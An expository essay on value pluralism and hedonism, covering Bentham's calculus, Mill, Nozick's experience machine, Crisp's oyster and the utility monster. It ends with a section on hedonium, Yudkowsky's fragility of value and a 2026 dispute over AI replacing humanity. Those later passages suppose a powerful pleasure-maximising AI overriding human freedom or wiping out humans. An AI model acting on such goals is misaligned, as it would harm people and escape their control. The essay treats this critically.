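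We can't tell monists from pluralists by counting the things each calls good. As Tucker points out in *Two Kinds of Value Pluralism*, a hedonist also thinks that many things are good, such as happy lives and happy worlds. But she thinks each of them is good because it is an episode of pleasure or contains pleasure. Her theory is monist because it has only one *good-making property*, a property that ultimately explains why things are good.

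In *Monism and Pluralism about Value*, Heathwood (2015) uses the same idea to explain why hedonism is monist even though there are many kinds of pleasure. For a hedonist, the pleasure of a morning coffee is good because it is a pleasure, and the fact that it is a pleasure of taste is irrelevant to its value.

### Bentham's calculus

Bentham wanted legislators to add up the pleasures and pains that a law would cause. His *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789) tells them to consider seven things:

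- **Intensity:** how strong the pleasure or pain is.
- **Duration:** how long it lasts.
- **Certainty:** how likely it is.
- **Propinquity:** how soon it will come.
- **Fecundity:** the chance that more of the same will follow.
- **Purity:** the chance that the opposite will not follow.
- **Extent:** how many people it affects.

Suppose a student wants to play her drums until midnight. She expects 3 hours of pleasure at an intensity of 4, which makes 12. Her wrists have an even chance of aching for 4 hours at an intensity of 3, which takes off 6. The practice has a one-in-five chance of getting her into a band and bringing her another 20 units of pleasure, which adds 4. Three neighbours will each lie awake for 2 hours at an intensity of 1, which takes off another 6. The total is 4, so she should play.

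Of the features Bentham used to measure a pleasure, only intensity and duration determine how good it is in itself, as Heathwood explains in an encyclopedia entry on hedonism. Most of the others concern what else might happen, or how many pleasures there are to count. Henry Sidgwick, a later utilitarian, thought that a pleasure's nearness in time should count only because nearer pleasures tend to be more certain.

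The sum makes sense only if intensities have ratios. The philosopher Franz Brentano thought it absurd that they could, and mocked the idea that the pleasure of hearing Beethoven might be 127 times the pleasure of a cigar. Heathwood correctly replies that one pleasure can be stronger than another even if no such ratio exists. But that only lets us rank pleasures, and Bentham needs to add them. If we know only that the student's pleasure is stronger than each neighbour's annoyance, we can't tell whether it outweighs the annoyance of all three.

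A hedonist could try to find the ratio between two pleasures by asking how many minutes of smoking a cigar would be as good as one minute of listening to a symphony. But someone who answers "a hundred" may be thinking of the symphony's beauty as well as its pleasantness.

Hedonists also have to decide how pain compares with pleasure. Bentham and Sidgwick held that a pain is exactly as bad as an equally intense pleasure is good. In *Value Theory*, Hurka describes a rival form of hedonism on which the pain matters more than the equally intense pleasure. If pain counts double, the student's total falls from 4 to −8 and she should put the drumsticks away. Two hedonists who agree about every pleasure and pain in the case can therefore disagree about what she should do.

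### Mill's higher pleasures

Bentham held that if the game of push-pin gives as much pleasure as poetry, it is just as good. Critics called this a doctrine for swine. Mill replied that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity, so an intellectual pleasure is worth more than a bodily pleasure of the same intensity and duration. He said the higher of two pleasures is the one preferred by nearly everyone who has experienced both.

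This reply puts Mill in a dilemma. Suppose reading a novel is better than taking a bath. If it is better only because it is more pleasant, Mill is just agreeing with Bentham. If the two are equally pleasant and the novel is still better, something other than pleasantness seems to add value.

Heathwood would still class Mill as a monist, since on Mill's view higher and lower pleasures are both good because they are pleasures. But Mill also needs to explain why higher pleasures are better. He could say they are better because people who have experienced both kinds prefer them. His theory would then have a single basic value, but that value would be what experienced people prefer, and they might prefer some things that aren't pleasures.

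Hurka interprets Mill's higher pleasures as combinations of an activity and the enjoyment of it. On this view, reading poetry without enjoying it has little value, and so does pleasure on its own, but enjoying poetry is very good. This may be the most attractive version of Mill's view, but a strict hedonist can't accept it because the poetry, and not just the pleasure, helps make the combination good.

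Mill also thought that some higher pleasures are worth more than any quantity of a lower one. This is a form of lexical priority, so it raises the same difficulties for utility functions as other lexical rankings. A monist can try to explain it by saying that lower pleasures such as baths get boring, so even a lifetime of baths gives less pleasure than a great novel. James Griffin objects that we may prefer a certain amount of one good to any amount of another even when the second never gets boring.

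### What pleasures have in common

We can add up pleasures only if they are all amounts of the same thing. On the *felt-quality theory*, this is a feeling of pleasantness that every pleasure shares. Sidgwick looked for such a feeling in his own experience and could not find one. The philosopher Fred Feldman makes the same point with the example of a man on a beach who enjoys the smell of the salty air and the warmth of the sun, two sensations that feel nothing like each other.

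Hurka has a good reply to this, which is that pleasantness could be like loudness. A trumpet and a drum sound very different, and nobody hears loudness by itself, but we can still say which is louder. In the same way, warmth and salty air could be equally pleasant while differing in everything else.

The felt-quality theory has another problem. Heathwood imagines a creature that has the supposed feeling of pleasure but is not attracted to it in the least. It would be strange to call this feeling pleasure. If it is pleasure, hedonists have to say that it makes the creature's life better even though the creature is indifferent to it.

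*Attitudinal theories* avoid this by defining pleasure in terms of what we like or want. Feldman counts a sensation as a pleasure if the person having it is pleased to be having it, and Heathwood counts it as one if she wants to be having it while she is having it. The indifferent creature therefore feels no pleasure. On Heathwood's version, we might also compare a pleasure with a pain by comparing how much we want the one with how much we want to be rid of the other.

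But the variety of pleasures is also a problem here. A woman can be pleased that her nephew passed his exams without feeling anything in particular. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Feldman and Heathwood seem to treat a pleasure like hers as an attitude and the pleasure of sunshine as a sensation. It is not obvious that an attitude and a sensation can be amounts of one thing.

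Some unpleasant experiences also seem to involve no attitude. Someone who lives with a whining refrigerator may stop noticing the noise, and realise only when it stops how unpleasant it was. Feldman denies that this is possible, because he thinks nobody can have an experience without being aware of it at the time.

Attitudinal theories may also lead away from hedonism. If the warmth of the sun is good for the man on the beach because he wants to feel it, other things he wants might be good for him for the same reason. Near the end of his life, Freud refused painkillers so that he could think clearly. A hedonist who says pleasure is good because we want it needs a reason to say that clear thinking was worth less to Freud than relief, even though he wanted it more. The felt-quality theory avoids this problem, but hedonists who accept it can't explain why pleasantness should matter to someone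 who doesn't care about it.

### Wanting pleasure and valuing it

Bentham believed that pleasure and pain determine what we do as well as what we ought to do. Many hedonists have argued from the first claim, psychological hedonism, to the second, ethical hedonism. Heathwood shows that this argument needs an extra premise, that only what a person wants for its own sake is good for her. But this premise belongs to the desire theory of welfare. If someone came to want knowledge for its own sake, the premise would allow that knowledge is good for her. Even if the argument worked, it would show only that each person's own pleasure is good for that person, not that we should maximise everyone's pleasure.

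Psychological hedonism is also doubtful in its own right. Joseph Butler, an eighteenth-century bishop, pointed out that people want esteem, love and knowledge, none of which is a pleasure. He argued that getting such things usually pleases us only because we already wanted them. For example, a man who enjoys his revenge must already have wanted his enemy to suffer, or his enemy's ruin would not have pleased him. He can't have wanted only the pleasure, because without another desire there would have been no pleasure to get.

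Butler's argument doesn't apply to every pleasure, since the smell of honeysuckle can delight someone who wasn't looking for it. A psychological hedonist can also reply that the man did want revenge, but only as a means to the pleasure he expected from it. Butler shows that we desire things other than pleasure, but he doesn't show that we desire them for their own sake.

To defend psychological hedonism in this way, however, we would need a similar explanation for every action. We would have to say that a soldier who chooses a painful death to save her comrades really wants a moment of heroic satisfaction, and that a father who makes a will cares about his own peace of mind and not about how his children fare after his death. Each of these explanations is hard to refute, but there is little reason to believe all of them.

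Ethical hedonism can be true even if psychological hedonism is false, because people may want things that are not worth having for their own sake. Sidgwick accepted ethical hedonism but rejected the argument for it from psychological hedonism. Hedonists can advise people not to aim at pleasure, since many people enjoy themselves most when they are absorbed in something else.

### Arguments for a single value

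Heathwood argues more directly for hedonism about welfare, using the example of a woman who has friends, knowledge and great achievements but takes no interest in them and doesn't enjoy them. It seems implausible that they make her life better. This is some evidence that nothing benefits a person unless she enjoys it, but it doesn't follow that the enjoyment is the only thing that benefits her. If Hurka's version of Mill is right, knowledge and enjoyment could be worth far more together than either is alone.

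A second argument is based on simplicity. Griffin lists accomplishment, autonomy, understanding, enjoyment and deep personal relations as the things that make a life go well. If there is a reason why these five belong on the list, it is presumably a feature that all five share and other things lack, and that feature then looks like the one property that makes things good. If there is no reason, the pluralist has left something unexplained.

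Heathwood suggests that the pluralist should ask the monist why only pleasure is good, because the monist may find this just as hard to answer. The philosopher Patricia Marino objects that an explanation with fewer principles is no better if there really are several values. Simplicity is a good reason to prefer one of two theories that fit our judgements equally well, but pluralists think monism fits them worse. Simplicity also doesn't favour pleasure in particular, since a theory on which only satisfied desires are good is just as simple.

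Monists can try to explain away the judgements that count against them. J. J. C. Smart suggested that we mistake reliable means for ends. If learning something nearly always pleases us, we may come to think that knowledge is good in itself, much as a miser comes to love money. This may well happen, but monists would have to show that it explains most people's belief in the value of knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that the argument could be reversed. If pleasure generally leads to achievement, perhaps we value pleasure only because we confuse it with its effects.

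A third argument for monism is that we can't choose rationally between goods without a common measure. Suppose someone got both enjoyment and understanding out of an afternoon. It makes no sense to ask which she got more of, just as it makes no sense to ask whether the earth's speed is greater than its size. The monist says that if enjoyment and understanding were separate goods, nobody could have a reason to prefer one to the other. Since we often do have such reasons, the monist concludes that a single value must underlie both.

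The argument that comparison requires a shared unit confuses comparing the amounts of two things with comparing how good they are. As Williams and Griffin argued, the second doesn't require a shared unit. For example, understanding Einstein's theory of relativity is surely better than enjoying one lick of a lollipop. Tucker distinguishes *weak pluralists*, who believe in several good-making properties, from *strong pluralists*, who believe in several kinds of goodness. A weak pluralist can accept a common measure, because pleasure and understanding may both add to one kind of goodness, as wages and rent both add to a landlord's income. The argument therefore counts at most against strong pluralism, and gives no reason to think that pleasure is the only thing that makes anything good.

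### Worlds with equal pleasure

The most direct way to argue for pluralism is to find two situations that contain the same amount of pleasure but differ in value. G. E. Moore imagined two worlds without minds, and therefore without pleasure, one beautiful and the other a heap of filth. He thought the beautiful one was better. Sidgwick disagreed, because he thought beauty had no value apart from someone's possible enjoyment of it. Many people share Sidgwick's doubt, and it is also hard to imagine the two worlds without enjoying one and recoiling from the other.

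W. D. Ross's examples are more persuasive than examples without people in them. In one, two worlds contain equal pleasure, but everyone in the first is virtuous and everyone in the second is vicious. In another, two worlds contain equal amounts of virtue, vice, pleasure and pain, but in the first the virtuous are happy and the vicious miserable, while in the second the virtuous are miserable and the vicious happy. Ross thought that few people would hesitate to call the first world in each pair better. If those judgments are right, virtue has final value, and so does the match between virtue and happiness.

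A hedonist might say that we prefer the virtuous world because virtuous people usually make others happy, so we can't help expecting more happiness there in the long run. This explanation is reasonable for the first pair of worlds, but less so for the second, where both worlds contain the same amount of virtue.

A better reply is that Ross's examples don't touch hedonism about welfare. A happy villain may have a life that is good for him, and that may be exactly what offends us about it. Someone can therefore agree with Ross about which world is better and still think that only pleasure makes anyone's own life go better. But she can no longer think that the best world is always the one with the largest sum of welfare, so a total utilitarian has to reject Ross's judgement. (Robert Nozick's experience machine, which gives its users pleasant illusions, is the usual test of hedonism about welfare.)

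### Regret

Michael Stocker argued for pluralism from the fact that we can regret giving up the worse of two options. Suppose a woman can spend the afternoon lying on a beach or discussing philosophy. The beach would make her day better, so she chooses it, but she is sorry to miss the understanding she would have gained. Someone who chooses a large milkshake over a medium one has nothing to be sorry about, because the large one contains everything good about the medium one. Stocker thought that if pleasure were the only good, the woman should have nothing to be sorry about either.

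Hurka (1996) replies that regret requires only that the lesser good is not part of the greater one. Suppose we can give Ann 10 units of pleasure or Bob 5, and we choose Ann. We can reasonably regret that Bob did not get his 5, even if pleasure is the only good, because Bob's pleasure is not part of Ann's. The same is true of pleasures that come at different times or feel different.

Stocker (1996) holds that this kind of regret already commits a person to pluralism about value. If only the total mattered, it would not matter who got the pleasure, just as nobody regrets seeing a film at one cinema when it would have been just as enjoyable at another. Someone who feels sorry for Bob is therefore treating each person as a separate source of value.

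Hurka answers that a theory is monist if it has one explanation of why good things are good, whatever it implies about regret. Anyone who insists that a theory allowing regret must be pluralist is assuming what Stocker set out to prove. Hurka also notes that concern about who gets a pleasure can't explain regret in cases that involve only one person. For example, someone who chooses the greater pleasure of eating bagels might still regret missing the lesser pleasure of a conversation.

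McIntyre (1996) also objects that regretting the loss to Bob is a kind of mistake, since it means considering Bob's life and ignoring Ann's. Hurka points out that this would count equally against pluralists, who regret the loss of understanding while ignoring the extra pleasure. He seems right that regret is poor evidence for pluralism. The beach example is persuasive mainly because most of us already think that understanding is good in itself. If we replace the understanding with the pleasure of gaining it, monists and pluralists can explain the regret in the same way.

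### Trading off values without a master value

Pluralists still need to explain how to choose between pleasure and knowledge when we can't have both. Thomas Nagel and others appeal to judgement, or what Aristotle called practical wisdom. They say a wise person considers everything relevant and sees what to do, without applying a formula. This describes many good decisions accurately, but it doesn't explain how the wise person reaches the decision, or how the rest of us could check it.

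A pluralist can say that each good adds less value the more of it we already have. Suppose a man has 16 free hours to divide between fun and study. Each hour of fun gives him one unit of pleasure, and each hour of study gives him one unit of knowledge. If the value of his time is √pleasure + √knowledge, spending all 16 hours on either gives a value of 4, while spending 8 hours on each gives about 5.7. The relative value of the two goods also depends on how much of each he already has. If he has 16 units of pleasure and 4 of knowledge, one more unit of knowledge is worth about twice as much as one more unit of pleasure.

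When hedonists talk about diminishing returns, they mean that more of the same thing gives less and less pleasure. The tenth doughnut gives less pleasure than the first, so a hedonist has good reason to eat something else. Pluralists add that even if the tenth doughnut were just as pleasant, its pleasure would be worth less in a life with plenty of pleasure and little knowledge.

According to Moore's principle of *organic unities*, things can be worth more or less together than the sum of their separate values. Suppose that reading a poem without pleasure is worth 1 and an unrelated pleasure is worth 1, but enjoying the poem is worth 10. Hurka describes two ways to account for the extra 8. It may belong to the combination, or the reading itself may become more valuable when the reader enjoys it. Ross's happy villains are another example, because their happiness makes the world worse when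 combined with vice. If there are organic unities, we can't find the best outcome by scoring each attribute separately and adding the scores. A utility function can still represent the ranking if it accounts for how the attributes combine.

Ruth Chang goes further and argues that extra pleasure can make a life worse by unbalancing it, even if everything else stays the same. Brian Hedden and Daniel Muñoz reply that balance is then a value too, so not everything else has stayed the same. Their reply preserves the principle that an outcome is better if it is better in one way and worse in none, but it requires adding balance to the list of values.

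In *Plural Utility*, the economist Sen (1980) applied pluralism to utility itself. On his *vector view*, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, different sorts of pleasure can have different sorts of value, and so can the satisfaction of different sorts of desire. Sen thought we should interpret Mill this way.

Suppose we score an evening first for intellectual pleasure and then for bodily pleasure. A concert scores (6, 2) and a hot bath scores (1, 5). As with any vector, we can't tell from the scores alone which is better. In later work, Sen described well-being as a vector of *functionings*, the things a person manages to do or be. *Sen on well-being* (2011) quotes him as saying that only a valuation function can convert this vector into a single number.

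### Moderate monism and moderate pluralism

Chang and Stocker think we can weigh different goods by how much they contribute to something broader, such as a good day. Critics suspect that "a good day" is itself a master value, which would make Chang and Stocker monists after all.

According to a recent argument, moderate versions of both monism and pluralism survive the standard objections. The defence of pluralism depends on which values explain which. A restaurant critic may compare two places by how good they are overall, but a restaurant is good overall because its food and service are good, not the other way round. Similarly, if a day is good because it contains pleasure and understanding, those values remain basic even when we use the day's goodness to compare them.

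Moderate monism is close to Mill's view. On this view, pleasure is the only basic value, but there are different kinds of pleasure, and a pleasure's kind affects how much it is worth. A monist can then say that good things differ in more than quantity, and that someone who chooses the better of two pleasures may still lose something distinctive.

The defence of pluralism seems stronger than that of moderate monism. Pluralists have to leave the weights of the basic values to judgement, but they can explain how we compare those values without a more basic one. Moderate monists still face Mill's dilemma, because they must explain why the pleasure of a great achievement is worth more than an equally intense pleasure from ice cream. They can say that a full understanding of pleasure would tell us, but nobody has yet supplied one. If they are right, a machine that only added up intensity and duration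 would still choose the wrong pleasures.

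## Thought experiments about maximised pleasure

If pleasure is the only good, more of it is always better, no matter where it comes from or who feels it. Philosophers have tested this by imagining far more pleasure than anyone has ever had, in one person's head, an enormously long life, an insatiable creature or a whole universe. They use these cases to challenge different claims, only some of which are specific to hedonism.

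### The experience machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined a machine that can give people any experience they like. A customer floats in a tank with electrodes on her brain, unaware that she is there, and believes that she is writing a great novel or making a friend. Every two years she comes out briefly to choose her experiences for the next two. Everyone else can plug in too, so she doesn't have to stay outside to look after anyone.

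Nozick thought we would refuse to plug into an experience machine, which could give us any experience we wanted. He argued that we want to do things, such as write a novel, and not just feel as though we had done them. He also argued that we want to be a certain kind of person, and that it is hard to say whether someone who has spent her life in the machine's tank is brave or kind.

His target was the claim that nothing matters to us except how our lives feel from the inside. Hedonism about welfare entails this claim, and so does any other theory on which only experiences can benefit a person. A desire theory of welfare does not, because the customer wants to write a novel and that desire goes unfulfilled in the tank. If hedonism is true, the argument goes, plugging in is better for her whenever the machine offers more pleasure than her ordinary life. But plugging in isn't better for her,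 so hedonism is false.

Hedonists usually reply that refusing the machine is poor evidence about welfare, because people refuse many things that would be good for them. They may also worry about power cuts or abandoned children, even though Nozick tells them to set such worries aside. Matthew Silverstein (2000) explains why we would care about reality even if only pleasure benefited us. In ordinary life, people who make real friends end up happier than people who daydream about them. We therefore learn to want real things, and we still want them when a machine offers the pleasure without them.

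This explains well why she would refuse, but it helps less with a variant that involves no choice. Shelly Kagan describes a businessman who dies contented, believing that his family loves him and his colleagues respect him, when in fact they were all pretending. Compare him with a man who has exactly the same experiences and really is loved. A hedonist must say that the two lives were equally good for the men who lived them. She can add that we know something the businessman didn't, and can't help imagining how he would feel if he found out. That may account for some of our pity. But even when told firmly that he never finds out, most people still wouldn't want his life for their children.

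Nozick's experience machine doesn't show that reality matters more than pleasure. Someone facing ten years of torture would probably plug in, and understandably so. Suppose a woman's welfare is her pleasure plus 30 if her friendships and achievements are real. Outside the machine, she has 60 units of pleasure, so her welfare is 90. She should turn down a machine that offers 85 units of pleasure and accept one that offers 95. So even if Nozick is right, one number can still rank her options, though that number can't be the amount of pleasure.

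### Haydn and the oyster

Plato used a thought experiment against hedonism long before Nozick's experience machine. In the *Philebus*, Socrates describes a life of perfect pleasure with no memory, knowledge or thought, and his opponent gives up on hedonism when Socrates says that this is the life of an oyster. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says hedonists can easily avoid this objection, since a creature that isn't conscious of its pleasure isn't having any.

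In *Mill on Utilitarianism* (1997), Roger Crisp imagines a soul in heaven waiting for a life on earth. An angel offers it a choice between the life of the composer Joseph Haydn and the life of an oyster. Haydn will write wonderful music, be cheerful and popular, and die at 77. The oyster will experience only a mild pleasure, like that of floating very drunk in a warm bath. When the soul asks for Haydn's life, the angel offers to make the oyster's life as long as the soul likes.

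Crisp's case challenges the assumption that pleasures add up without limit within a life. Suppose Haydn averages 50 units of pleasure a year, for a lifetime total of 3,850, and the oyster gets 0.01 units a year. The oyster matches Haydn's total after 385,000 years and exceeds it from then on. Making its pleasure a thousand times fainter only delays this to 385 million years. As long as each year adds the same positive amount, the oyster's total will eventually exceed any fixed total.

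It doesn't help to add other goods to the list. Suppose Haydn's music and friendships are worth another million units. The oyster then needs about 100 million years instead of 385,000. Pluralists who add up goods and put no limit on the value of pleasure therefore have the same problem as Bentham. (The repugnant conclusion raises a parallel problem about adding up welfare across people.)

One response is to count each further year of life for slightly less. If each year is worth 0.9999 times as much as the year before, Haydn's total hardly changes, at about 3,835, while the oyster's can never exceed 100. But the same rule applies to anyone who lives a long time, so in year 100,000, a year as good as Haydn's would be worth less than the oyster's first. A year of agony that late would hardly matter either, which is hard to believe about someone in agony at the time.

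Mill's solution is to give Haydn's higher pleasures lexical priority over the oyster's. To see the difficulty with this, imagine a series of lives that starts with Haydn's, in which each life is twice as long as the one before and 1 percent less pleasant per year. Every step looks like an improvement, since the total pleasure almost doubles. After about 850 steps, the pleasure per year has fallen to the oyster's level. If each life is better than the last, then by transitivity the final, oyster-like life is better than Haydn's. Someone who prefers Haydn's life must therefore say that at some step, doubling the length can't make up for a 1 percent drop in quality. If no length of oyster life is enough, there must also be a step where no extension could make up for that drop. It is hard to see where this step would be, or why it would be there.

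Like any lexical ranking, this one also gives implausible results when chances are tiny. It implies that Haydn should give up every hot dinner for the rest of his life for a one-in-a-billion chance of an extra minute of composing.

The other option is to choose the oyster. In the 1920s, the Cambridge philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart concluded that a similar life would be better than a far richer one if it lasted long enough, and he did not think our distaste for this conclusion counted against it. A hedonist can support McTaggart by pointing out that we probably imagine being bored, and the oyster is never bored. That seems right, but many people will still want Haydn's life after setting boredom aside, because the oyster's life contains so little.

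### The utility monster

Nozick's other famous case is an objection to adding up pleasure across individuals. He imagined a *utility monster* that gains far more from whatever other people give up than those people lose. Suppose an apple gives an ordinary person 1 unit of pleasure and gives the monster 100, and there are ten apples to divide among nine people and the monster. Giving each of them one apple produces 109 units in total, while giving the monster all ten produces 1,000. A total utilitarian should therefore give the monster every apple, and should even sacrifice people to it if it gained enough pleasure from eating them.

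In practice, adding up welfare usually favours the poor, because the more someone has, the less she gains from getting more. Smith (2026), in *The problem(s) with utilitarianism*, uses the example of taking a billion dollars from Elon Musk and dividing it among 10,000 working-class people. Musk would hardly notice the loss, while each worker would get a life-changing $100,000.

But even with diminishing returns, the nine people get almost nothing if the monster gets enough more pleasure than they do from the same number of apples. Suppose an ordinary person's pleasure is the square root of the number of apples she eats, and the monster's is 100 times the square root of the number it eats. Total pleasure is then highest when the monster gets 10,000 times as many apples as any one person, which leaves each of the nine with about a thousandth of an apple.

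Rejecting hedonism doesn't help much here, because the argument works for any kind of welfare that we add up. The priority view, which gives extra weight to people who are badly off, does slightly better. If the monster gets 100 units from every apple and we maximise the sum of the square roots of everyone's welfare, each ordinary person gets about 0.09 of an apple and the monster gets the other 9.2. The opposite policy is to help whoever is worst off, however little good it does. A happy monster then gets nothing extra once it is better off than the others. But a miserable monster that gains almost nothing from each apple could take nearly all the apples.

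Derek Parfit replied that we can't really imagine the utility monster. For it to deserve all of humanity's resources, its life would have to be millions of times more worth living than ours, and nobody has even a dim idea of what that would be like. If we picture a greedy man enjoying his dinner, we are judging a different case. Parfit's argument is a fair reason to distrust our reaction to the monster, but not a reason to think that the monster should get those resources. The argument would also be much weaker if such beings turned out to be possible.

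Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021) that digital minds may be utility monsters, beings that gain far more wellbeing from resources than humans do. Minds that run on computers could need fewer resources than we do, feel pleasures outside the human range, or think so fast that they live through centuries in one of our years. They could also copy themselves, so a population of moderately happy digital minds could have as strong a claim to resources as one ecstatic utility monster. Shulman and Bostrom prefer the term *super-beneficiary*, which doesn't imply that benefiting a lot is monstrous.

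They look for a compromise. Suppose super-beneficiaries get 99.99 percent of the world's resources and humans get 0.01 percent. A total utilitarian regards this as 99.99 percent as good as giving the super-beneficiaries everything. If digital minds also make the world vastly richer, 0.01 percent could be far more than humans have now, so most people might like it nearly as much as keeping everything for themselves. The compromise appeals to anyone who is unsure whether utilitarianism is true. A strict utilitarian, however, would still want the super-beneficiaries to have the last 0.01 percent, since utilitarianism gives her no reason to leave it to humans.

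### A universe of hedonium

*Hedonium* is hypothetical matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible per unit of resource. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considers a machine that maximises pleasure by converting all the matter it can reach into hedonium. This would include people, because human bodies use most of their energy for purposes other than producing pleasure, such as keeping warm, moving and thinking, and so produce less pleasure than hedonium would with the same resources.

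This case is an objection to the idea that pleasure is worth maximising without limit, whatever else is lost. It combines the features of the earlier cases. Nobody achieves anything, as in the experience machine. The same simple experience goes on for ever, as with the oyster, but at the highest intensity instead of the lowest. Everyone else loses out to whatever produces the most pleasure from the available resources, as with the monster.

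The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky drew two theses about human values from cases of this kind. *Complexity of value* is the thesis that no short description captures what people care about, because it includes friendship, freedom, discovery, humour and much else, and doesn't reduce to one principle. *Fragility of value* is the thesis that if a powerful agent pursues most of these things but leaves one out, the result may be nearly worthless. He compares this to dialling a phone number with one wrong digit, which does not connect the caller to someone 90 percent similar to the intended person. In his example about boredom, a mind that shared all our values except the wish for novelty might find the best experience and repeat it until the end of time.

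It is tempting to reply that a happiness maximiser would look after freedom anyway, because people are happier when they are free. Yudkowsky's answer depends on what the maximiser is able to do:

1. An agent that values only happiness values freedom only as a means to it.
2. It keeps a means only while it has no better use for the same resources.
3. Freedom is a good means for a government, which can't do much to people's moods directly. It is a poor one for an agent that can redesign brains, or replace them.
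4. So an agent with enough power would drop freedom, although a weak agent with exactly the same goal would protect it.

Suppose a unit of resource produces 5 units of happiness when people choose how to spend it and 3 when an official chooses for them. A happiness maximiser lets them choose. If someone then invents a brain implant that produces 500 units of happiness per unit of resource, letting people choose produces 495 fewer than the implant would, so the maximiser stops letting them, even though its goal hasn't changed. For the same reason, a pleasure-maximising law-maker's good record on freedom would be poor evidence about what she would do with much better technology.

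The argument is convincing about means, but fragility also requires an agent strong enough to reach extreme outcomes and an omitted value that gets in the way of the agent's goal. Mathematical models make these conditions exact. Katja Grace, a researcher on AI risk, also objects that a goal may be slightly inaccurate throughout instead of missing a whole part. Computer-generated faces, for example, are never perfect copies of human faces, but they don't usually lack a nose. This is a reasonable point about goals learned from many examples. It is less comforting about a goal that someone picks for its simplicity, since "maximise pleasure" does leave out whole parts of what agents care about.

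Neither thesis refutes hedonism. Yudkowsky describes what humans care about, and a hedonist can agree with the description and still think that humans care about too many things. A universe of hedonium would be a disaster by our standards, but the hedonist says that those standards are wrong and that the outcome would be excellent.

*Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss* (2019) takes nearly this view, using the older word "utilitronium". It suggests that if such bliss is possible, it may not be outrageous to regard the history of life so far as stepping stones towards it. The paper points out that classical utilitarianism began as an ethic for legislators, who could not turn the world into pleasure, so its followers seldom had to face this implication. But it holds that, for the foreseeable future, even strict utilitarians must aim at "gradients of intelligent bliss", meaning lives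 that are always happy but happier at some times than others, so that people can still respond to what happens around them.

Defenders of hedonium, which is matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, are right that the word "matter" makes it sound dead. By hypothesis, it feels better than the best moment of anyone's life, and critics who picture grey sludge leave out this pleasure, the only feature that is supposed to count. But people who turn down the experience machine already know that its experiences would be wonderful. If they refuse because they think life in the machine would lack friends and achievements, they have the same reason to reject a universe of hedonium, which would contain no people at all.

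Even a convinced hedonist has reason to hesitate, because nobody knows which arrangements of matter feel pleasure, and a maximiser that got this wrong could fill the universe with something that felt nothing. Bostrom also suggests a bargain much like the one over digital minds, in which we keep the Milky Way and give the other hundred billion or so galaxies to hedonium. A pleasure maximiser would give up only a tiny fraction of the total by accepting, but a strict one would again refuse.

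### The dispute of September 2026

In September 2026 an argument began over whether people at AI companies want a future like this. In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026) accused utilitarians at these companies of imagining a cosmos full of blissful AIs, and warned that they might risk human extinction to create it. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit in San Francisco, so the criticism came from someone who believes the technology can be dangerous.

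The accusation combines a largely correct claim about a theory with a claim about people. Under hedonistic total utilitarianism, if AIs could turn the same resources into more pleasure than humans can, a universe of happy AIs would be better than a universe of humans, and humanity's disappearance would be bad only because of the pleasure lost. But many people who accept a theory would never act on its most extreme implication, so the claim about people requires evidence of what particular employees believe and do.

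Sibarium (2026), in *‘Suicidal Compassion’*, reported on a May 2025 blog post by Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works on the document that Anthropic uses to train its model's values. Carlsmith wrote that near-term AIs "might well be conscious" and objected to a default plan of treating them as property with no rights. Anyone who thinks suffering matters, utilitarian or not, could make this argument against mistreating AIs, and it doesn't imply that AIs should replace us.

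Émile Torres, who spent ten years in the movement that wants to build superintelligence and now opposes it, gives a clearer example of people welcoming replacement. According to Torres (2026), in *The Profoundly Dangerous Intersection of AI Welfare and Utilitarian Ethics*, an employee of Elon Musk's company xAI argued online that we should build a "worthy successor" and accept our fate if it killed us for our atoms. Musk fired him. Torres adds that Musk has since called humanity a "biological bootloader" for superintelligence, after the small program that starts a computer and then hands over control. These remarks are evidence that some people in the industry are relaxed about human extinction, but not that pleasure is the reason, since someone can admire a successor for its intelligence without caring how it feels. They also don't show a company risking human survival to create happy machines.

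Torres's own, more political worry is that utilitarians at AI companies might persuade governments to grant AIs moral standing, which would give an ethical excuse for neglecting human needs. In November, *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) made a related complaint about effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Williams thinks the movement has become too close to AI companies and too open to handing the future to the AIs they build.

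Several people answered Hendrycks in *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, a discussion on an effective altruist forum. One wrote that effective altruists are almost obsessively worried about human extinction, and that a utilitarian can easily favour human survival, since she might doubt that AIs can feel anything or think that they could well be miserable. Another pointed out that an AI with the wrong goals would not maximise anyone's wellbeing, so a utilitarian who wants happy AIs still has to work out how to control their goals. Someone else replied that an AI might pursue its own wellbeing very effectively and wipe us out in the process.

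Bostrom made an older utilitarian argument for caution in 2003. He calculated that, for a total utilitarian, cutting the risk of losing a good future by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years, because the future could be so long and so large. A utilitarian who thinks haste is dangerous should therefore be in no hurry. But this only partly answers Hendrycks. Bostrom's calculation is about the risk of losing the future's value, and for a hedonist, a universe of blissful AIs would keep that value even without humans. The utilitarian case for human survival therefore depends on predictions about how well AIs would live without us, and these could change.

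Another commenter complained that Hendrycks assumes impartiality is wrong because it leads to a conclusion he dislikes. Impartiality also required slave owners to free their slaves, which they disliked. The commenters had doubts about his alternative too, which he calls *eigenism* and they describe as giving more moral weight to those more closely connected to us. One said that a table in the eigenism paper gives the family dog about 75 percent of the weight of all strangers from different cultures combined.

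Hendrycks co-wrote *AI Wellbeing* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026), which measures what the researchers call the functional pleasure and pain of AI systems. They also made images designed to put models in a state of very low wellbeing, then advised against doing this on a larger scale, as a precaution. So Hendrycks and his opponents both allow that the welfare of AIs might matter, but they disagree about whether it could ever matter enough to justify losing humanity.

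Noah Smith, an economics blogger, published his essay on 22 September. It was prompted by a post from a blogger called Bentham's Bulldog, who argued that insects matter more than people but added that this is a minority view even among utilitarians. Smith considers most objections to utilitarianism familiar to anyone who has taken an introductory philosophy class. Besides the utility monster, he mentions Ursula Le Guin's story about Omelas, a city whose happiness depends on one person's misery. He thinks people have coped by applying utilitarianism only where such problems don't come up, and that AI will make this harder.

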